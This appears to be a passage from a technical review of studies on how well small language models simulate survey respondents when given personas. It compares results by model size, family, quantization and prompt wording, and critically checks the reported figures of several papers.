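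The profile seems to have had little consistent influence on this model's answers. Zhong and colleagues also gave the models the same demographic facts scattered through a conversation about careers or investments. They measured the earth mover's distance between each respondent's answers in the two formats, then divided it by the distance between randomly paired respondents. A ratio of 1 means the answers for one person are no more alike than those for two different people. Llama 8B scored 0.996 with the career conversations and 0.975 with the investment ones. Llama 70B scored 0.946 and 0.899, so somewhat more of the demographic information carried over between formats.

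One example concerns a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia and his confidence in elections. Given the profile as a list, Llama 8B chose option 3 of 4, with the explanation that it was defaulting to a middle option. After each of the two conversations, it chose option 1, "a great deal", though in one case its explanation gave the man's confidence as "none at all".

The team calls the model "stochastic" and attributes its result to random noise. Noise is a better explanation than the model treating respondents as individuals, but it doesn't fit all the figures. Within a demographic group, Llama 8B's answers varied only 0.581 times as much as people's, whereas purely random answers would vary widely. Answers that vary so little but lie far from the centroid must cluster away from it, which suggests a consistent bias as well as noise. Another of the paper's measures complicates this reading.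 When the team averaged the differences in distance instead of counting respondents, Llama 8B's answers were closer to the centroids than people's were. Both results can be true if the model was much closer for a minority of respondents, or if the two measures use different scales.

Replacing the list of attributes with a conversation lowered the average homogenization rate of the seven models from 66.2 to 43.8 percent, and GPT-5.1's from 80.8 to 32.4 percent. In a smaller test with 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved significantly further from the group centroids. The team argues that conversations preserve more individuality, but most models' alignment scores also fell, so here too some answers may have moved away from the group without moving towards the person.

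### Are larger models more consistent?

A model's size also affects how consistently it answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They tested models with 1 billion to more than 670 billion parameters and included 23 of them in the comparisons by size. They set the temperature to 0, the least random setting, and gave each model the 71 items in 250 different orders.

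The standard deviation of each item's answers across those runs fell significantly as models grew, but models with more than 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that switched between two neighboring options would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it gave the less common answer one time in ten.

Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling effect may explain part of the improvement in consistency. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, to a degree rarely seen in people, and scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary.

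Detailed personas generally moved the trait scores in the expected direction, but their effect on consistency varied. The personas included a Buddhist monk, a teacher, and clinical profiles of antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), answers were less variable with the monk and teacher personas than with a plain assistant persona, more variable with the schizophrenia persona, and not significantly different in variability with the antisocial persona. Of the two clinical personas, only the schizophrenia one clearly supports the claim in the paper's summary that "misaligned" personas increase variability. Even that result is ambiguous, because a model might answer inconsistently as part of playing someone with disordered thinking.

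Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the prompt made the answers of the 19 models under 50 billion parameters much more variable, but made those of the four larger models less variable. The design explains part of this. When a model sees each item alone at temperature 0, the order of the questions can't affect its answer. But if the conversation stays in the prompt, the model gets a different text in every run, and an early change can affect every later answer.

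A large model may use its earlier answers as a record of the character it is playing, while a small one may react to superficial features, such as the number it has just given. The team didn't test this explanation. They could have replaced the earlier answers with random numbers, or kept the questions and removed the answers, to see which part of the history was responsible. Researchers using a small model get steadier answers by asking each survey question in a fresh conversation.

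### Why studies disagree about size

Researchers who report that larger models are better, worse or no different are often measuring different things. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would answer yes to a question. Suppose also that a small model ignores the persona and says yes half the time for both groups, while a large model always says yes for A and no for B. The large model correctly shows that A is more likely to say yes, but the small model's percentages are closer to the real ones.

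| | Real people | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in group A | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Yes in group B | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 0 points | 100 points |
| Individuals' answers matched | – | 50% | 60% |
| Share of answers that must move to match the group | – | 10% | 40% |
| Same answer when asked twice | – | 50% | 100% |

The large model is easier to steer, more consistent and better at predicting individuals, but its response distribution is much worse and it makes the gap between the groups five times too large. A single model can show all of these results on the same question.

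Larger models tend to be more steerable, meaning that a persona moves their answers further. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 and reports that the larger models placed different political personas further apart on a political compass and in more distinct clusters. Only the larger models used the added detail in richer persona descriptions. The models followed the economic half of a left-wing authoritarian persona much more reliably than the authoritarian half.

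The accuracy of group predictions also tends to improve. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 20 datasets of human answers and choices. Their score is

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of a uniform guess),

where the error is the total variation distance from the human answers. A perfect prediction scores 100, and spreading the probability evenly over the options scores 0. Scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling brought a similar gain. Qwen2.5's instruct model scored −12.04 with 3 billion parameters, 23.76 with 32 billion and 27.61 with 72 billion.

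*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) reports a similar trend in 85 base models that shared an architecture and training text but differed in size and training compute. As compute increased, the models made steadily smaller errors in predicting the World Values Survey answers of groups defined by seven traits, including country, age and religiosity. This is better evidence than a comparison of commercial releases, which differ in many ways besides size.

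The benefits varied by country. In a separate set of 35 open-weight base models, performance on general benchmarks explained 60 percent of the variation in accuracy for Canada but only 6 percent for Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues also estimate that 83 times more computation could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. That estimate extends a straight line far beyond the data, and the power law they use elsewhere in the paper never reaches zero.

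How well a small model performs can depend heavily on the test method. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct scored −21.36 on SimBench, much worse than a uniform guess, but *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) ranked it first of five models. In that study, its average distance from the opinions of American demographic groups was 0.13, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The larger Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random.

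The two teams used different questions and measured the answers differently. Lutz and colleagues used the probabilities that the models gave to the answer options. In 88 percent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999, much like the large model in the table above. It often picked the most common view, but the distance measure penalized it for giving almost no probability to the others. Hu and colleagues had instruct models write out a distribution in percentages, so a model could report a 60–40 split. A small instruct model may estimate these percentages badly even if its option probabilities are reasonable.

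Larger models still stereotype. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60 to 69 percent in models' simulated answers. In its World Values Survey test, two Claude models and the larger Llama exaggerated the influence of country in nearly all 32 combinations of question and country.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the same problem in newer models. Across three models, party identification accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it does among real respondents, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on every measure. However, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other. Gemma-4-26B-A4B's answers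 on different issues were also more closely linked than Qwen3.8-27B's, although the two models are almost the same size.

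## Do model families respond differently?

Small models from different families can answer the same social question very differently, even when they are similar in size. A family is a series of models that one developer releases under a shared name, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Some differences between families are larger than any effect of a persona, but several shrink or reverse when researchers ask the question in another format.

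### A local custom against a personal preference

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found some of the largest differences between model families. They built PACT, a set of 318,720 short scenarios in which a model chooses between a local custom and a personal preference. Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country determines the custom. The customs come from two existing collections: NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries, and CultureAtlas, which draws on Wikipedia and covers 149 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a plausible conflicting preference for each custom.

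For example, a guest at a meal in India could wait for the host to begin, as is customary, or start eating while the food is hot. PACT presents each conflict in three configurations:

- The guest wants to start, but the host favors the custom.
- The guest favors the custom, but the host would rather start.
- Both would rather start.

The model replies either that the actor should follow the culture or that the preference is acceptable, and gives a one-sentence reason. Neither reply counts as correct, so the table below shows which way each model leans, not its accuracy.

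| Model | Preference allowed, CultureAtlas | Preference allowed, NormAd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Llama allowed preferences more often than any other open-weight model. Borah and colleagues also rank it above GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI's proprietary model, but GPT's figures are doubtful. The paper reports identical GPT figures for the two collections, but elsewhere it gives 36.8 percent for CultureAtlas, which would put GPT ahead of Llama on that collection.

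Most models were more likely to allow a preference that went against the custom when both people shared it. On NormAd, Llama allowed the preference in 35 percent of cases when only the actor held it, 37 percent when only the receiver did, and 75 percent when both did. On CultureAtlas, the corresponding figures for DeepSeek were 10, 1 and 61 percent. The prompt wording may explain part of the 1 percent figure. The choice it gives is whether the actor should follow the custom or "their personal preference", but when only the receiver holds the preference, the actor wants to follow the custom.

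Mistral almost always chose the custom, even when both people wanted something else. It departed from the custom in 0.8 percent of cases overall. Because the three configurations are equally common, it can't have done so in more than about 2.4 percent of the cases where both people preferred something else.

The order of the other models depends on the scenarios. On CultureAtlas, DeepSeek allowed preferences about seven times as often as OLMo, but on NormAd, OLMo allowed them about ten times as often as DeepSeek. Model size mattered less, and the ranking stayed the same when Borah and colleagues tested larger versions of the five open-weight models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters. Llama's rate fell from 34 to 29 percent, Qwen's rose from 13 to 17 percent, and Mistral's stayed below 2 percent.

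### Country, age and gender

The receiver's country changed the answers more than anyone's age or gender did. Borah and colleagues put the shifts at 7.8 percent for country, 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender, but don't show how they calculated them. In their detailed results, the models allowed the preference 1.38 percentage points more often for a younger actor than for an older one, and 0.50 points more often for a younger receiver. They also allowed it more often for women than for men, by 0.83 points for actors and 0.43 for receivers. Llama reacted most strongly to age, with a 5.3-point gap between younger and older actors on NormAd.

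The rate ranged from 2.7 to 35.2 percent across receivers' countries. The models were more permissive in Western and Latin American settings and stricter in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Llama was most permissive for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and strictest for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the country label because every country comes with its own customs. A model that lets a diner in the United States leave a small tip, but tells a visitor to Afghanistan to cover her hair, may be responding to the custom rather than the country. The actor's country is a fairer comparison because, like age and gender, it varies within the same scenario. The models allowed the preference in 12.2 to 16.7 percent of cases, depending on whether the actor came from the receiver's country, a nearby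 one or a distant one. That 4.5-point gap is still larger than the age and gender effects.

The choice of model mattered most. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.354 between model and answer and 0.121 between the receiver's country and answer.

### Which models did a persona bring closer to people?

To compare the models with people, Borah and colleagues asked 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of the NormAd scenarios. The participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The models answered the same two questions, first without a persona and then as a person from one of these countries with a given age and gender.

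The error in the table is the gap between how often models' and people's answers followed the custom, averaged over the two questions. The last two columns show how often each model chose the preference when asked what it would do itself. They come from a separate check of whether the order of the options mattered.

| Model | Error, no persona | Error, persona | Preference chosen, custom as option A | Preference chosen, custom as option B |
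|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.278 | 0.217 | 58% | 12% |
| Qwen | 0.188 | 0.146 | 7% | 32% |
| DeepSeek | 0.092 | 0.128 | 38% | 57% |
| Llama | 0.091 | 0.107 | 23% | 22% |
| Mistral | 0.158 | 0.168 | 42% | 19% |

Personas brought OLMo's and Qwen's answers closer to people's and moved DeepSeek's, Llama's and Mistral's further away, though Mistral's only slightly. GPT's result is unclear. Borah and colleagues write that it got worse, but the error they report fell from 0.145 to 0.107. GPT's errors with personas are also identical to Llama's, which suggests a copying mistake.

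OLMo's improvement is also hard to interpret. When asked what it would do itself, it chose the preference 64.8 percent of the time without a persona and 64.9 percent with one, yet its error fell from 0.373 to 0.321. Since its overall rate hardly changed, the way it was compared with people probably changed. The other question gives better evidence of improvement, because both models moved toward the human rate, which the reported errors imply is about 25 percent. OLMo's rate fell from 43 to 39 percent, and Qwen's rose from 3 to 11 percent.

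Without a persona, every model's error equals the difference between its overall rate and the human rate. A model could therefore have zero error while allowing preferences in all the wrong scenarios, as long as its overall rate matched the human rate.

The order of the options explains much of OLMo's distance from people. OLMo tends to choose option B, so swapping the two options cut its preference rate from 58 to 12 percent and moved it from the most to the least permissive of the five models. The instructions for participants describe option A as the custom, and the models probably got the same order in the main comparison, because their rates there are close to those in the column with the custom as A. Averaged over both orders, OLMo's rate would be 35 percent, much closer to the human rate of about 27 percent.

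Mistral's rigidity in the main PACT test also depends on the prompt. In the survey, when answering for itself, it chose the preference 43 percent of the time. The main prompt states the custom and names the two replies "FOLLOW_CULTURE" and "ALLOW_PREFERENCE", whereas the survey prompt shows only two actions. Mistral may be less likely than other models to reject an option explicitly labelled as culture.

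Borah and colleagues then presented the survey in five formats: a compact prompt, a questionnaire, a paragraph of prose, a list of labelled fields and a minimal prompt. OLMo was the most sensitive to the format. In all five, models matched people's answers about what is appropriate better than their answers about what they would do themselves, and personas gave no consistent improvement. The minimal prompt lowered the average error by 8.6 percentage points, which is more than OLMo gained from a persona. It did so mostly by making models follow the custom more often.

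Which family benefits also depends on the task. In the study by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, Gemma was the only model that rated politeness better when given demographic descriptions. In other tests, family makes little difference. For example, Fröhling and colleagues found that both Llama and Qwen showed an advantage for personas on questions that divide people.

### Stability and movement in moral role-play

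A model's average answer can hide variation between personas, which is usually what researchers want, and variation between repeated runs with the same persona, which is noise. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured the two separately. It used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Fifteen models answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas.

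For persona p and question q, let μ(p,q) be the average of the ten ratings and σ(p,q) their standard deviation. Moral robustness is

R = 1 / (average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions).

For each question, τ(q) is the standard deviation of the 100 persona averages μ(p,q). Moral susceptibility is

S = average of τ(q) over all questions.

A model that always rates a question 5 as the monk and 3 as the soldier is perfectly robust on that question, because neither rating varies between runs. The difference between the two personas' ratings still raises the model's susceptibility. Across the 15 models, robustness and susceptibility were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03.

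Robustness scores differed between families, from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to about 108 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most of this gap comes from taking the reciprocal of a small number. The average standard deviations behind these scores are 0.31 and 0.009 on the six-point scale, so even DeepSeek V3's ratings varied by much less than one step. The test also used a temperature of 0.1, at which most models give nearly the same answer each time, and every model's robustness score approaches infinity as the temperature approaches 0.

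Model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the logarithm of robustness, far more than the average of about 36 percent expected from randomly grouping the 15 models into six families. Size had no consistent effect. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 28 and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 10, so two models in one family can differ almost threefold.

Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Family accounted for 54 percent of the variation, which could easily be chance (p = 0.137). Moving up one size within a series raised susceptibility by 0.056 (standard error 0.035), which could also be chance. Costa and colleagues conclude that susceptibility does not depend on family, but 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

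They suggest that robustness comes mainly from the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and susceptibility from the original training on text. Their experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training, because developers differ in both and they tested no base models. They also tested no small open-weight models. The open-weight models they used, from the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 series, have far more than 14 billion parameters.

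### The Political Compass in 14 languages

*Navigating the digital spectrum* compares two families of small models more fairly, using four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. It tests them on all 62 Political Compass questions in 14 languages and at three levels of numerical precision. For each combination of model, precision and persona, it uses Latin hypercube sampling to draw 300 prompt versions that vary the language, introduction, instructions, answer symbols, option order and persona wording. This method covers the choices for each factor evenly without running every possible combination.

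Language was one of the strongest influences on a model's score apart from the persona, often moving it by 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes that run from −10 to +10. But changing the language did not change the order of the personas, and languages with less training data, such as Slovenian, did not move the scores more than French or German. *Navigating the digital spectrum* therefore attributes the shifts to translation and other measurement effects, not to a separate political outlook in each language.

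Personas moved the larger models' scores much further. Gemma 12B's economic score was −2.73 by default, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics.

Option order alone could shift scores a lot. A model that always picked the first option in the original order would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. The authors therefore reversed the answer labels and symbols in different versions so that such habits would cancel out. As a result, a score near the center can come from either a moderate model or one that ignores the questions.

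To tell these apart, they measured directional agreement, the share of questions on which a model's most likely answer points in an expected direction. For the default answers, that direction was libertarian-left. A model that ignores the questions scores 0.50, and Gemma 1B scored exactly that on both axes, so its central position does not show that it is politically moderate. They also measured extremeness, the share of answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The table gives the economic results for models of similar size.

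| | Gemma 4B | Qwen 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement, default | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Extremeness, default | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Extremeness, centrist persona | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Gemma and Qwen models of similar size leaned left about equally often, and the lean grew with size in both families. The families differed more clearly in how strongly they answered. A centrist persona made the two larger Gemma models avoid the extreme options much more than the larger Qwen models did.

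The families also reacted differently to temperature. Changing it had little effect on the spread between personas or the noise in Gemma's answers, but lowering it made Qwen's answers much more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A ranking of families by consistency, like the one from the moral role-play test, may therefore depend on the temperature.

In an English-only test, the models wrote a reply before choosing an option. Letting Qwen reason before the reply moved its economic score 0.33 points to the left on average, though the two modes also used different sampling settings. An instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" was associated with a larger shift, of 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction, depending on the model and mode.

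### Does compressing a model change its answers?

Researchers often quantize small models, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Standard weights use 16 bits, so a 4-bit version needs roughly a quarter of the memory. Two teams that report using the same model may therefore have run different versions of it.

In the Political Compass study, quantization had the smallest effect of all the factors. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 8 or 4 changed extremeness and directional agreement by at most 0.05. This is reassuring for persona research because the comparison included models with as few as 1 billion parameters and used the same prompts and questions throughout.

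Stronger compression can make models less likely to reject stereotypes. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the share of answers that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 percentage points of the full-precision figure. At 2.8 bits and below, the share fell by 25 to 54 points.

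The two families failed in different ways. Qwen's two most compressed versions just repeated the opening in 26 and 53 percent of answers. Gemma at 2.2 bits kept writing, but endorsed the stereotype more often than before. The size of that increase is uncertain, because it was 17 points when one AI model judged the answers and 5 points when another did. In a survey, Qwen's failure would probably show up as unusable answers, while Gemma's could be mistaken for a change in opinion.

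File names don't reliably show how compressed a model is, because a compressed version usually keeps some of its weights at higher precision. The "3-bit" versions that Ferrara tested stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. Both models are also larger than those in most persona studies, so quality may collapse at a different level of compression in a model with 4 billion parameters.

A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), quantization switched 36 percent of Ministral 8B's answers to 61 questions about pansexual people from biased to unbiased or the reverse. This was one of the most lopsided cases in the study. Smaller switches in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score, but they would still matter to a researcher simulating individual respondents.

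The measurement method can even reverse the apparent effect. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that compression increased stereotypes in generated text but seemed to reduce them when they were measured from probabilities. Compression made all the candidate sentences less likely, which narrowed the gap between stereotyped and other sentences without making the model less biased.

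### What a family name covers

Models in one family, such as Llama or Mistral, tend to share training text, instruction tuning and a chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply). Comparing finished models can't show which of these causes a difference between families. Most of the family differences in PACT also rest on one small model per family, so they could equally be differences between individual models. The larger versions ranked in the same order, which makes a family effect more likely but doesn't show what causes it.

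Instruction tuning is a plausible cause of the differences between families because it moved the PACT models in different directions. The instruct version of Llama allowed preferences much more often than its base version, and Qwen's did so slightly more often, while DeepSeek, Mistral and OLMo moved towards the custom. Borah and colleagues point out that Meta describes its tuning as aimed at helpfulness and safety, which might encourage a model to respect what a person wants, while Mistral describes little beyond following instructions. They present this only as a correlation, since developers reveal little about their tuning data. Base models are also worse at picking one of two labels when asked, so part of the shift may occur because instruct models understand the task better. A broader test compares base and instruct versions across 23 models.

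Models in the same family can also behave differently from one release to the next. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them complete another as that person. They then checked whether scores on the two questionnaires correlated as they did among 2,058 real people. Over 139 pairs of questionnaires, the simulated and human correlations agreed about equally well for Gemma 4 31B (0.70), Llama 3.1 70B (0.73) and Qwen 3.8 27B (0.70). But among three Llama releases, the newest did worst on two of the three main measures.

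The three families also differed despite their similar scores. For 27 pairs, the researchers swapped the questionnaire shown to the model with the one it had to complete. The results in the two directions correlated at about 0.7 for Gemma and Llama, but only 0.14 for Qwen.

To find out what causes a difference between model families, researchers would have to change one factor at a time, for example by tuning the same base model on two sets of instructions or running one instruct model with and without its usual template. Until then, it is safer to attribute a result to the exact release, precision and prompt that produced it than to the whole family.

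## How much of the change comes from the wording of the prompt?

Rewording a prompt can change a small model's answers to a personality questionnaire more than giving the model a different person to imitate. Schwager and colleagues found this in most of the 13 models they tested, by varying the persona and the wording in the same experiment. Most earlier researchers had varied only the wording, so they could show that it changes answers but not how its effect compares with that of a persona. Schwager and colleagues use the term "prompt artifact" for a change that comes only from wording or formatting.

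### Five personas and 625 wordings

The models were instruct versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 4. They answered the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad as each of five invented characters, one of them the 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga. The team then prepared five versions of each of four other parts of the prompt:

- the wording of the persona description (the original and four rewrites)
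- the task instruction (five versions modeled on published studies)
- the wording of the item, such as "is talkative", "has a lot to say" or "is often chatting"
- the symbols for the answer options: 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5

Combining them gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for each persona and item. For every prompt, the team took the response distribution from the probabilities of the five option symbols.

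For each persona and item, they computed the average pairwise distance, which is the mean earth mover's distance over all pairs of the 625 response distributions (about 195,000 pairs). They then averaged these distances over all combinations of persona and item.

| Model | Big Five, scale steps | Dark Triad, scale steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.682 | 0.752 |
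| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.583 | 0.724 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.504 | 0.516 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.638 | 0.759 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.592 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.053 | 1.058 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.718 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.603 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.626 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.728 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.542 | 0.815 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.643 | 0.877 |

A model that put all its probability on a randomly chosen option each time would score 1.6 steps on a five-point scale. Qwen3-0.6B scores two thirds of that, and most of the other models score about 40 percent of it. These distances compare two prompts drawn at random from the 625, which usually differ in three or all four of their parts, so they don't measure the effect of a single small edit.

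Larger Llama and Qwen models gave steadier answers than the smallest ones, but Qwen improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. In the Ministral and Gemma families, the smallest model's answers changed least.

The team also varied one part of the prompt at a time while holding the other three fixed. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. Instructions had the largest effect on Qwen models, and option symbols on Llama models. Unlike the smaller Qwen models, Qwen3-14B was also unusually sensitive to the wording of the item.

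### The artifact share

To compare wording with personas, Schwager and colleagues pooled the prompts for all five personas, which gives 3,125 distributions per item. They then worked out how much of the variation among these distributions goes with each part of the prompt. With N prompts and a distance d between each pair,

total variation = (sum of d² over all pairs) / N.

For one part of the prompt, such as the task instruction, they did the same calculation separately within each of its five versions and added up the results. What remains is the variation that persists when the instruction stays the same. The share explained by the instruction is therefore

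explained share = (total variation − variation within versions) / total variation.

The artifact share compares the four kinds of rewording with the persona:

artifact share = sum of the four rewording shares / (that sum + the persona's share).

A smaller design with two personas and two instructions shows how this works. Suppose the model always puts all its probability on one option:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
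|---|---|---|
| Persona A | option 2 | option 4 |
| Persona B | option 3 | option 5 |

The six distances between the four answers are 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 20, so the total variation is 20/4 = 5. The two answers within each persona are 2 steps apart, which gives 2²/2 = 2 per persona and 4 altogether, so the persona explains (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2 of the variation. The two answers within each instruction are 1 step apart, which gives 1²/2 = 0.5 per instruction and 1 altogether, so the instruction explains (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. The artifact share is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent.

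On the Big Five, the artifact share was above 50 percent for most items in most models. The persona's influence was close to zero in the smallest models and grew with size, but the artifact share of some items stayed above 50 percent even in the 14-billion-parameter models. On the Dark Triad, the median item in most models had an artifact share between 80 and 100 percent.

The artifact share compares the combined effect of four kinds of rewording with the effect of one persona, so it would be 80 percent if all five parts of the prompt mattered equally. A model can therefore be above 50 percent on an item even if the persona matters more than any single kind of rewording.

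The artifact share also depends on which personas the researchers choose. A description that mentions yoga, mentoring and late-night coding gives little information about whether someone is manipulative, so five such people might answer the Dark Triad questions in much the same way. If they did, even a model that portrayed them perfectly would have a high artifact share, because its answers would barely differ between personas. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may carry too little information about the traits. The characters are invented, so there are no human answers to show how much their answers should differ.

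The calculation also leaves out interactions. For example, if a persona changes the answers under one instruction but not under the other four, the calculation assigns most of that effect to neither the persona nor the instruction. Much of the variation in the experiment falls into this unexplained remainder, so an artifact share of 60 percent doesn't mean that wording caused 60 percent of all the change.

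Some of the versions aren't quite equivalent either. One instruction tells the model to "respond in a way that matches your description", while others just ask it to rate the statement. Another gives enjoying time with others as an example, which could affect answers to the items about extraversion. Part of the instruction effect may therefore be a reasonable response to a different request. The persona rewrites change the meaning even more. In the original, the 28-year-old sometimes puts off reviewing her finances, but in the last rewrite she is struggling financially and under heavy economic pressure. Yet in most models, persona rewording was among the changes that affected the answers least, which suggests that the models weren't using much of the description.

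### When a steady answer is a bad sign

Changing some parts of the prompt barely moved Llama-3.2-1B's answers. Rewording the persona description had little effect because the answers hardly depended on the description at all. The persona explained almost none of the variation in this model's answers, so their stability is not evidence of robustness. The answers did depend on the option symbols, which is why the model's overall distance was still 0.815 steps.

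A robust model's answers would stay the same when the description of a person is reworded but change when the prompt describes someone else. Measuring only the effect of rewording can't distinguish such a model from one whose answers don't depend on the persona.

Uncertainty can also make a model look steady. If a model gives every option equal probability whatever the prompt, the distance between its response distributions is zero. A low score such as Ministral-3-3B's 0.504 is therefore a good sign only if the persona clearly affects the model's answers.

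Answers spread almost evenly across the options can also distort comparisons with people. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on questions from the American Community Survey, a large census questionnaire. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. For example, the models favored the letter A. Once the team randomized the order to remove these biases, the answers were spread almost evenly, regardless of model size. The models then appeared to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers, even though they might know nothing about those groups.

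### Value questions without a persona

Schwager and colleagues kept the answer options in the same order throughout. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) reversed the order and tested nine other changes. They used 62 questions from the World Values Survey and no personas. The other changes were three kinds of typing error, synonyms, a full paraphrase, a paraphrase combined with reversed options, adding or removing a middle option, removing "don't know", and a plea not to refuse.

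Nine models answered each version 25 times. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the 25 answers to the changed version had exactly the same distribution as the 25 answers to the original. The last column shows the average across all ten changes.

| Model | Options reversed | Paraphrase | Both | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 53 | 45 | 63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 66 | 44 | 62 |
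| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69 | 55 | 24 | 62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53 | 53 | 48 | 59 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 47 | 29 | 29 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 44 | 40 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 16 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. That holds within the Llama family, but the 7-billion-parameter Mistral did as well on average as the 70-billion-parameter Llama and Google's much larger Gemini.

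The strict criterion also penalizes models for ordinary randomness. If a model is equally likely to pick either of two options and answers the same prompt 25 times on two occasions, the two sets of answers will have the same split only 11 percent of the time. The two smallest Llama models varied a lot between repeats of the same prompt, while Mistral, Phi and Yi almost never did. Much of the small Llamas' apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be noise. Comparing two sets of answers to the original prompt would have shown how much.

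The order of the answer options changed the models' answers by more than noise can explain. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was modest for some, but Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often. When the list was reversed, "don't know" moved from last to first, and this model's rate of "don't know" and unusable answers fell from 19 to 2 percent, which is consistent with a preference for the last option. It's less clear whether position alone is responsible, because the paper's printed example keeps each option's number when the order changes, but according to its description of the method, the numbers were reassigned. If they were, a preference for high numbers could look like a preference for the last option.

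Two of the changes alter the question itself. People also answer differently when a survey offers a neutral option or drops "don't know", so a shift in the models' answers after these changes isn't purely an artifact of the prompt. The team added a neutral option to four-point scales and removed it from five-point ones. All nine models' average answers were closer to the center when the neutral option was available.

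### Steady on repeats, unsteady on rewording

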